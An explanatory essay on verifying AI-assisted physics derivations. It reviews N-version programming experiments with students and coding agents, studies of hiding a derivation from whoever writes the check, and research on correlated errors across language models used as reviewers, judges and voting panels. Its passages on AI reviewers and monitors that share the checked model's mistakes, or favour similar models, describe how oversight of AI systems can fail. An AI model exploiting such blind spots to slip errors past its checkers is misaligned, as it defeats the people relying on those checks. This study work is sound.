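Knight and Leveson tested independence directly by asking 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. A program failed a test if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs was wrong.

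The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million test cases.

Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

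In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. One such fault involved three points on a straight line, where some students checked whether the angle at one point was 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be 0. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input on which the second did.

Knight and Leveson attributed the common faults to programmers finding the same parts of the problem hard. They thought none of these faults came from unclear wording in the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities.

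However, the same mistake does not always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers to six significant digits, and borderline cases came out wrong. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input in only eight cases. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors could produce correlated failures, because some special inputs are difficult for several parts of a program to handle.

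Avizienis and some of his former students objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also found dependent failures. Voting can still help when failures are dependent. In Knight and Leveson's data, three programs voting together failed about 17 times less often, on average, than a single program.

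### The same experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They gave the original specification, word for word, to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. The five tools included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the languages were Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests.

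Of 48 programs written independently from the same specification, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

That ratio of 3.7 understates how closely the failures matched, because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. One program, which failed 10,469 times, also accounts for about three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

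The most common fault was in the test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the conditions depend on. The right test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for a triangle whose angles are all below 90 degrees, but the circumcircle of a flat triangle can be much larger. The points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of 5.05. If the given radius is 2, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

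The circumcircle, like the small-angle formula for the pendulum, is a familiar result that works only in some cases. Ron and colleagues trace many of the common failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle problem is better described as hard than ambiguous, since the specification plainly asks whether the points can be contained within or on a circle.

Two other conditions involved a real ambiguity, because the specification let programmers measure angles either clockwise or anticlockwise. The choice should have been harmless, but the six-digit comparison could give different results for the two directions when an angle was extremely close to the limit. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used one direction and the reference program used the other, so the Gemini programs failed some tests even though the specification allowed their choice.

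Voting reduced failures here too. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one very poor program. Without it, the means would be about 173 and 123. Voting could do little about the failures on the 419 inputs, because 31% of the groups contained at least two of the 18 programs that failed on them, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

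### Many problems instead of one

Results from one missile problem may not generalize. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. The study describes the problem statements as precise and unambiguous, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain shared failures.

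The main measure compares the improvement from voting with the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. A value of 1 means the two are equal.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
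| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, and using five programs instead of three barely changed that share. Changing the prompt had little effect, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the best single model.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. In one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the arrangement of the values. Comparing only the test results would have made the mistakes look more varied than they were.

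The study's models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, so its results may not hold for current systems. Its calculation for independent failures also assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that variation in difficulty makes programs fail together even when they share no misconception, so the low values don't measure shared misconceptions alone. Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary and extreme inputs separately to reduce this effect. Even on the ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance.

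### Comparing two results instead of voting

A vote among independently written programs gives a correct answer only if most of them are right. Comparing a derivation with its check code reveals an error whenever their results disagree, even if both are wrong.

Knight and Leveson's critics argued that a voting system should count as failing only when the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it can't deliver an output when someone needs it. They were right about missile defence, but the critics' definition is more useful for a formula and its check, because a physicist can stop and investigate when the two disagree, as the Gothenburg trains could stop at a red signal.

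On that definition, variation in difficulty does less harm. In the earlier example with independent errors, each side was wrong on 20% of problems, and 0.3% of agreements were wrong. Suppose instead that each side is wrong on 40% of the harder half of problems and on none of the easier half. Both are now wrong on 8% of all problems instead of 4%. If they still give the same wrong number in 5% of those cases, 0.6% of agreements are wrong, compared with 12% when half of each side's errors came from a common source.

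The programming experiments can't show how often wrong physics results would match. Every output in the missile problem is true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same condition must agree. A physics formula usually gives a number, so wrong answers can differ from each other, although errors in convention tend to make results wrong by the same few factors.

The experiments suggest that a few test values are not enough. If someone picks two of the 48 agent-written programs at random, there is a 48% chance that exactly one belongs to the group of 18. Comparing the two could then expose the fault, but only on about one random input in 2,400, and a set of 200 random inputs has about an 8% chance of including such an input. Similarly, comparisons at small amplitudes don't expose the small-angle assumption. Choosing test values by hand may not help, since Knight and Leveson suspect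 that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

### Without a known right answer

All three experiments scored programs against a reference. Knight and Leveson used their well-tested program, Ron and colleagues wrote one and validated it with 82 tests, and Nogueira and colleagues used solutions written by people. Without these references, the researchers could have counted disagreements but not the cases in which two programs were wrong in the same way.

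A physicist working on a new problem usually has no known answer to check the programs against. They have to estimate the shared errors from similar problems whose answers are already known, and those problems may be easier.

Even a good reference program can't expose an error in the specification, because it follows the same specification as the programs under test. If the missile specification had contained a wrong formula, a program that implemented it correctly would have passed.

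Some early projects therefore duplicated the specification as well. Knight and Leveson describe one that used formal mathematical methods to compare two independently written specifications before programming began, so that the engineers could repair faults at that stage. In another experiment, the programmers worked from specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three. Knight and Leveson considered these independent only in syntax. A physicist who describes the pendulum once in words and once as an equation has the same problem, because someone who assumes small swings will probably assume them both times.

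## Whether hiding the derivation from the author of the check helps

A new session with an AI model starts with an empty context, so it can easily serve as a second author. Context isolation means having the check written in a new session without access to the derivation. This prevents direct copying, as long as the derivation's choices don't reach that session some other way.

### What to pass on and what to hold back

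In the earlier example of a particle in a thermal bath, the variance of the velocity in one direction is 1, but a derivation that misreads the noise strength gives 0.5. An isolated check would go like this:

1. The user describes the physical system, which is a particle of mass 1 in a fluid at temperature 1, with friction coefficient 1 and Boltzmann's constant set to 1.
2. The user defines the quantity as the average of v² in one direction, once the particle has reached equilibrium.
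3. The user states the units and any convention that the requested answer depends on.
4. A new session receives this text and nothing else, and writes a program.
5. The user compares the program's output with the formula only when the program is finished.

The new session doesn't get the derived spectrum, noise amplitude, code or expected number, so it has to work out the noise from the temperature. If it does that correctly, the program prints 1.005 and the missing factor of 2 is obvious.

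*VADE* (2026), a system that builds tasks for AI agents from professional documents, applies similar rules when an agent reproduces an analysis. The agent receives the objective, the evidence and the conventions for units, signs and precision, but not the reference analysis, its derivation or any earlier attempt. The requested outputs have neutral labels such as "output-001", presumably because a descriptive name could reveal the method.

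Stating the expected result in the task can undo the benefit of hiding the derivation. If the new author is asked to "verify that the variance is 0.5" and first gets 1.005, they have a reason to look for a factor of 2. The average kinetic energy, v²/2, is 0.5 in these units, so a program that averages it instead of computing the variance would match the wrong formula.

A helper function is a less visible way for an error to reach the check. Suppose the first session wrote a function that gives the particle one random kick, with √Δt where it should have √(2Δt), and the user passes it on to save time. The new author may call it without reading it and so repeat the error.

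| Added to the description of the system | Program's output | Comparison with the derived 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.005 | Reveals the error |
| "The noise has strength 2" | 1.005 or 0.503, depending on how the author reads it | May reveal the error |
| The helper function | 0.503 | Hides the error |
| "Verify that the variance is 0.5" | 1.005, or about 0.5 after an adjustment | May hide the error |

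The author of a check may also find the derivation in shared files. In *OpenSkill* (2026), a separate session writes the tests for an agent's work without being told where the correct answers are, but the file system doesn't block access to them. A physicist who leaves the derivation in a shared project folder takes the same risk, since a coding agent asked to write the check usually starts by looking through the files.

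Feedback can also break the isolation, for example if the user replies that the result is twice as large as expected, because that reveals the expected result before the next attempt. In the procedure behind *PHYRD*, a solver attempts each problem from its statement alone, and any change to the statement requires a new blind attempt.

### Reviewing, recomputing and deriving again

A fresh session can review the derivation, write check code from the definition of the quantity, or derive the result again from that definition. A reviewer starts from the formula, so the formula remains a common source. Writing the code or the new derivation from the definition removes that common source.

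Some designs hide only part of the derivation. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), an experiment on AI agents whose mathematical tools return false results, the reviewer sees the problem and one claimed result, but not the reasoning or the identity of whoever produced it. A faulty argument therefore can't mislead the reviewer, but the reviewer still knows which result to expect.

Deriving the result again lets the user compare the two derivations line by line and find where they differ. But a model that derives the same result twice will often follow the same textbook method and may make a mistake at the same step. Code written to check the result uses a different method, so it is less likely to repeat an algebra mistake such as a lost factor.

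### Tests written with the faulty code in view

The closest evidence on writing a check from the definition comes from software testing, where the program under test takes the place of the derivation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write programs for tasks from three standard collections. They kept only programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs, and for each task chose the one whose fault was hardest to expose. The same models then wrote tests, either later in the same conversation or in a new session with only the task description.

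The tests from the fresh sessions detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for those from the continued conversations. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one, so the higher rate was not due to tests that rejected every program.

Another comparison used only new sessions and varied their contents. Adding the faulty program to the task description lowered detection by about 13 percentage points. Removing the description and leaving the program lowered it by only another 2 points, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step, or to question their own tests afterwards, did not bring detection back to the level reached with the description alone.

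The number of tests and the amount of code they exercised did not explain the gap either. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less often than tests written with the program in view. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the gap comes from the expected values. A model that has seen the program may choose an input that exposes the fault, then record the program's wrong output as the expected value.

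Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured this directly on 318 faulty methods from real Java projects. They ran every test on both the faulty method and its corrected version. A test that passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one confirms the bug, and a test with the opposite outcome exposes it. (An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), had counted every test that passed on faulty code as misled, but about 94% of such tests also pass on the corrected code.)

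They tried several inputs. The descriptions in the table are short specifications by a model that had read the faulty method and was told not to quote it. The figures are averages over 13 model configurations, which typically wrote several thousand tests each.

| What the test writer saw | Tests confirming the bug | Tests exposing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 |
| Faulty code and a description | 146 | 122 |
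| Faulty code, with instructions to look for bugs first | 174 | 138 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 |
| Description only, written after looking for bugs | 87 | 230 |
| Neither code nor description | 64 | 95 |

Adding a description helped little while the code remained visible. Looking for bugs helped much more when the code was then removed. For a derivation and its check, this favours removing the formula from the context over leaving it there with a warning to be sceptical.

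Models that wrote more bug-exposing tests from correct code also tended to write more bug-confirming tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this may be because some models wrote more tests overall, since the correlation was 0.72 when measured with percentages instead of counts. All the models compared date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

The model that wrote the description had read the faulty code, so its description could repeat the bug. The study measured how often this happened. Two people inspected the descriptions from two models and found that 15% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% of those by Qwen3-Coder-Plus still contained the bug. Half of Gemini's descriptions with the bug led to at least one test that confirmed it, compared with 7% of its other descriptions. The specification for an isolated check should therefore come from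 the original question, because a summary of the derivation may contain the error.

Most faults went undetected in these experiments even with isolation. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the AI was given inputs known to trigger the fault and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. These rates may not carry over to physics, because the author of a unit test usually has to state the right output in advance, whereas check code computes it.

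### Reviewing the result in a fresh session

The evidence for a fresh review is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct.

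| What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced it | 27.1% |
| The finished work and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and a first review | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that a review in a fresh session did significantly better than an ordinary review in the same session. That result came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same-session review 25.7%. In the second run, the same-session review scored higher. Song later excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. With that run excluded, the difference is 1.5 points and is not significant. However, the fresh session did significantly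 better than a second review in the old session.

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026) reanalyzes a comparison between fresh and same-session reviews. The fresh reviewer saw neither the conversation nor the original request, so the comparison can't separate the effects of withholding each. Of the planted errors found by a fresh review, a same-session review, or both, 60% were found by both. For two fresh reviews, the overlap was 52%. Starting afresh did not visibly change which errors the model noticed, though using a different model was associated with less overlap.

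The scores are rough. A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by comparing Korean keywords, and many of the fresh reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the planted errors they found. It also counted any real defect that nobody had planted as a false alarm.

Repeating the review mostly added false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song used the same 30 pieces with a more generous matching program. One fresh review found 2.6 real errors per piece and raised 5.2 false alarms. After a second round, in which the reviewer had asked questions and received answers, the totals were 3.0 real errors and 8.5 false alarms, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. A second review from scratch had the lowest F1, 0.263, but this condition was run only once. About half of that drop comes from the scoring, which penalizes the second reviewer for finding the same error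 again.

More rounds of review helped in a study of coding agents. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking an agent's work on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and visual tasks such as small games (VisualBench). A separate critic started in a fresh context, ran its own tests and returned its findings to the agent, which revised the work. On Terminal-Bench, two rounds raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.6%, and four raised it to 66.1%. Song's reviewers read the same text each time, which may be why they ran out of real errors. A critic that can run the program can also support its complaint with a failing case.

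Every critic saw the task and the agent's changes, and the study also varied whether the critic saw the full record of how the agent had worked. The first two columns give the percentage-point gain in accuracy over no added checking, and the last gives the net preference of human judges. Each cell covers two versions of the critic's instructions.

| What the critic saw | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | VisualBench |
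|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | +5.9 and +6.9 | +5.1 and +6.6 | +21.2 and +23.8 |
| Task, changes and full record | +8.4 and +9.5 | +6.1 and +3.9 | +13.2 and +21.6 |

Hiding the record from the critic helped on the visual tasks, hurt on the command-line tasks and made little difference on the software repairs. On command-line tasks, the record may contain facts that the changed files don't show, such as which commands failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend hiding the record by default, partly because reading it made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding tasks. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whichever model had done the work, so the gains from having a critic may come partly from using a different model.

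None of these reviewers wrote a numerical check from a definition. The results suggest that a fresh context alone modestly helps a reviewer who can still see the finished answer.

### Checking one piece at a time

A derivation can also be split up so that each reviewer sees only what one step requires. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) gave an early reason to do this. When its researchers asked ChatGPT whether a whole chain of reasoning was correct, it nearly always answered "Correct", so it was right only about half the time on most sets of problems. They proposed checking each step against only the premises it needs.

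*Agent-based Learning of Materials Datasets from Scientific Literature* (2023) describes another method from that year, Chain-of-Verification, in which the model drafts a reply, answers a series of verification questions about it independently of one another, and then revises the draft. In a later variant, from *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a more capable model reads the first answer and writes the question, and the original model answers it without seeing that first answer. The question can still reveal something about the first answer, as the request to verify 0.5 does.

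Separating the questions doesn't give the model facts it lacks. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested Chain-of-Verification without outside tools. The error rate fell from 21.7% to 18.8% on questions about molecules, rose from 5.8% to 6.0% on crystals, and barely changed on formation energies. According to the paper, this is because the model can't supply a reference value it doesn't have, however the question is asked.

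*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, September 2026) applies this kind of separation to calculations and a proof in F-theory, a branch of string theory. One AI agent directs the work and records every assumption, derivation and computation in a shared ledger, where each entry lists the earlier entries it depends on. Before deriving anything, the agent has to write down how it reads the problem and which conventions it will use.

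Two kinds of reviewer then work from the ledger:

- A step verifier sees one entry and the entries it depends on, and nothing else. Its instructions are to restate the claim, decide whether the listed entries support it, and try to confirm it by another route or in special cases.
- A full-solution verifier sees the problem statement and the whole ledger. It works backwards from the answer, looks for missing steps and unrecorded assumptions, and recomputes key quantities.

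Both have their own computational tools, so they don't have to rely on the original code. The system withholds the final answer until the full-solution verifier accepts it.

The pendulum example shows why both verifiers are useful. Suppose one entry states that the period is 2π√(L/g) and cites only the linearized equation as support. The step verifier can find a missing factor of 2, but it receives the small-angle assumption as a premise. The full-solution verifier also receives the question, which specifies a release from 90 degrees, so it can reject the assumption. Giving a reviewer less to read makes copying harder, but it can also remove the facts that contradict a bad premise.

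The check combines a review with a fresh calculation, but it isn't fully isolated because both verifiers see the claimed result. Morgensztern and colleagues say the system was more reliable in their own use than ordinary chat interfaces. They also warn that a reviewer can miss a defect in the derivation, just as its author did, and that no one can examine an assumption until it is written down.

### What a fresh session still shares

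A new session has the same weights as the old one, so it keeps any habits from training. In the missile-program experiment, the coding agents worked separately, yet 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same inputs.

No one has measured what share of the shared errors in physics derivations comes from copying, and the benefit of hiding the derivation depends on that share. In the earlier example, each side was wrong on 20% of problems and half of its errors were shared, so an agreed answer had a 12% chance of being wrong. Suppose hiding the derivation made the copied errors independent. If copying caused half of the shared errors, the chance would fall to 7%. If it caused nine tenths of them, the chance would fall to about 1.8%, with 1.5% from errors still shared and 0.3% from independent errors that happen to match.

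Both sessions also share the problem statement. Lu and colleagues observe that where a physicist would ask for clarification, language models tend to pick one reading at random without justifying it. If the choice were random, isolated sessions would sometimes choose differently, and their disagreement would expose the ambiguity. But a model that strongly favors one reading will choose it every time, so the sessions won't disagree and the ambiguity will stay hidden.

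The user has to state the conventions the answer depends on, or the two results may not be comparable. But if a convention is taken from the derivation, any mistake in it carries over to the check. In the particle example, giving the temperature is safer than giving the noise strength, because the temperature is part of the question and the noise strength is a step in the solution.

### When the isolated program disagrees

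If the author of the check can't see the derivation, they may solve a different problem. When Zhao and colleagues gave test writers neither the code nor a description, only 57% of the tests passed on at least one version of the method, compared with 81% when the writers had a description. The rest either did not run properly or checked for behavior that neither version had.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) describes how a test author who has to guess the intended behaviour writes tests that reject correct code. It warns that developers learn to ignore a check that rejects good code a third of the time. It proposes a short numbered list of what the code must do, with one test for each item. The evidence comes from small functions, and the method caught nothing in purely algorithmic tasks.

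A mismatch in physics therefore needs to be diagnosed before anyone changes the formula. When a blind attempt differs from the reference solution, *PHYRD* names three possible causes: an error by the solver, ambiguous wording, or a defect in the reference.

More than one of these can occur at once. Suppose the user asks for "the variance of the velocity" and forgets to say "in one direction". An isolated author might simulate all three directions and add the variances, which gives 3. The derivation gives 0.5, so the results differ by a factor of 6, with a factor of 3 from the wording and a factor of 2 from the misread noise.

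The user can see from the program that it adds three components, then correct the wording and open another session without mentioning the 0.5 or the factor of 6. The new program prints 1.005, and the remaining factor of 2 can't come from the number of directions. If the user had instead asked the second author to explain the factor of 6, the question would have revealed what answer to aim for.

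## Whether a different model makes different mistakes

A second AI model has different weights, so having it write the check might remove habits that a new session of the same model would keep. But the two models may share those habits, because AI companies train their models on largely the same textbooks, papers and code. If one model learned from those books to default to the small-angle approximation, other companies' models may well have the same default. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, therefore treats the vendor's name as weak evidence of independence. It adds that companies may fine-tune models from a common base or distil them (train them on another model's outputs).

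*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is not enough to show whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models mostly agree by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts the overlap expected by chance, but it counts two different wrong answers as a match, whereas a physicist comparing a derivation with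 its check would see that they disagree.

The table applies three measures to the earlier example, in which each side is wrong 20% of the time and unrelated wrong answers match 5% of the time. The middle column gives the chance level for each measure.

| Measure | Errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, out of cases where both are wrong | 5% | 91% |
| Same wrong answer, out of cases where at least one is wrong | 0.6% | 35% |
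| Correlation between the two sides' errors (wrong = 1, right = 0) | 0 | 0.44 |

Kim and colleagues use the measure in the top row for multiple-choice questions. With four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones match a third of the time. But models don't guess evenly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D only about 15% of the time, even when the options were shuffled. Two models that avoid the same letter will match more than a third of the time even if they share no misconception. Ding therefore estimated the chance level by shuffling each model's actual wrong answers among the questions, and got 27% to 38%, depending on the pair.

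Agreement when both are wrong leaves out how often both are wrong on the same question. For a derivation and its check, what matters is the product:

chance that the check repeats an error = (chance that the check is wrong when the derivation is) × (chance that they match when both are wrong).

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combine the two in the measure in the middle row. They ask each model every question five times, pair each answer from one model with each answer from the other, and leave out the pairs in which both are right. Of the remaining pairs, they count those in which both models give the same wrong answer. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and two wrong answers coincide with probability h, the chance level is

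p₁p₂h / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2 and h = 0.05, this gives the 0.6% in the table. The excess over chance is then rescaled so that 0 means no more sharing than expected and 1 means the maximum.

Tieman and Markou estimate h for each question from the wrong answers of all the other models. This is a reasonable way to find pairs that are unusually alike, but it can hide errors that all the models share. If every model wrongly uses the same textbook default, h is close to 1 for that question, and the measure counts the matching answers as chance. A physicist comparing two results would still be misled, so the uncorrected figure is the better guide to what a check would miss.

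For numerical answers, researchers can correlate the models' residuals, meaning each model's answer minus the true value. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) did this with forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77. Zero is the wrong baseline for that figure because the same outcome, 0 or 1, is subtracted from both forecasts, which makes the residuals move together. Suppose yes and no are equally likely and two forecasters pick probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their residuals have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The correlation to expect by chance depends on how much the forecasters know, so 0.77 alone doesn't show how much error the three models share.

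### How alike the errors are

Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard with answers from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random guessing. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing, because most of the questions have ten options.

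Choosing models from different companies made matches only slightly less common. On Helm, two models from the same company matched 2 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added nearly 8. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

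The trend has at least two possible explanations. Better models make fewer accidental slips, so the questions they still get wrong may be mostly those with a tempting wrong answer. Some answer keys are also wrong, so two strong models that correctly answer a mislabelled question count as sharing an error. Experts, for example, first marked GPT-6 Astra's correct physics answers wrong.

Ding's comparison used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Sonnet, the wrong options matched on 10 of 15 questions, and with Claude Opus 4.7 they matched on 6 of 12. The first two results are well above Ding's chance levels, while the result for Opus could be luck. When two models shared a mistake, they also tended to repeat the same wrong answer in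 most of their attempts. The samples are small, and Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled.

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much a compression program could shorten two models' responses when it compressed them together. If two texts share patterns, the program can reuse patterns from one to shorten the other. They corrected for simple similarities, such as using the same characters equally often, by repeating the measurement on scrambled text.

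Models whose responses had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Tieman and Markou call this structural difference inferred generative-process diversity, because they take it as a sign that the models produce answers differently. After they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22, and was −0.34 on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Differences in meaning did not predict independent failure, so two models can phrase and argue things differently and still make the same mistakes.

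A correlation of −0.34 is too weak to establish that any particular pair of models makes different mistakes. The 20% of pairs that differed most in structure still shared about half as much excess error as the 20% that differed least. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

### Votes among many models

A physicist who asks ten models and takes the most common answer may get less accurate results than by asking only the best model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tried voting with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

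Some of the 15 models were weak, with accuracies as low as 58%, but that alone doesn't explain the result. The average accuracy was about 75%, and if all questions were equally hard, most of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be correct about 98% of the time. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues also found that the strongest models resembled one another more than they resembled weaker models from their own companies. That comparison included correct answers, however, so strong models would look alike even if their mistakes were unrelated.

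The theory of voting explains why adding models helps so little. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, then n votes carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. The panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Nine votes with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2, and by the same formula an unlimited number of such votes would be worth only 2.6.

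*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the error rate of a majority vote has a floor. In its model, whether an AI system is right depends on a hidden score with a part common to all systems and a private part. If the common part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance and each system is right with probability α, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

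where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For systems that are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.5, the floor is about 12%. With ρ = 0.1 it is 0.4%.

Comparing the models' answers can reveal errors that a vote misses, as it can with separately written programs. In the Colombian test, the vote was wrong on about 48 questions, and on all but five of them at least one model had the right answer. But the 15 models disagreed on at least 67% of all questions, so investigating every disagreement would mean investigating most of the test.

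Some of the hardest questions were about a legal document that nobody had given to the models, and combining different models can't make up for the missing document.

### When a second model helped

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide the broadest evidence for using a different model as the judge. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge whether solutions were correct. They measured a judge's value as the accuracy of the solutions it accepts minus the accuracy of all the solutions.

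Suppose 60% of solutions are right and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is 9 points. Judges from another model family produced larger gains than judges from the same family, and self-checking produced the smallest. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

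Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own work, perhaps because they already check themselves while solving. Qwen3 models checked themselves in 96% of their answers. The study used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, which are weaker than current ones. Its judges also saw the proposed answer, whereas an isolated check is written without seeing it.

Reviewers may also favour models like themselves. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to grade free-text answers without a key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better when the same questions were multiple-choice and graded against a key. One cause of such errors, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

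Song tested GPT-5.4 as a second reviewer on the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%, a statistically significant difference.

But GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. One of its reviews found 64 of the 150 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came within about 4 points of the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. Song had only Claude's work to review, and separating reviewer strength from model difference would also require having both models review work by GPT-5.4. If using a different model is what helps, adding a Claude review to a GPT-5.4 review should then find more errors than adding a second GPT-5.4 review.

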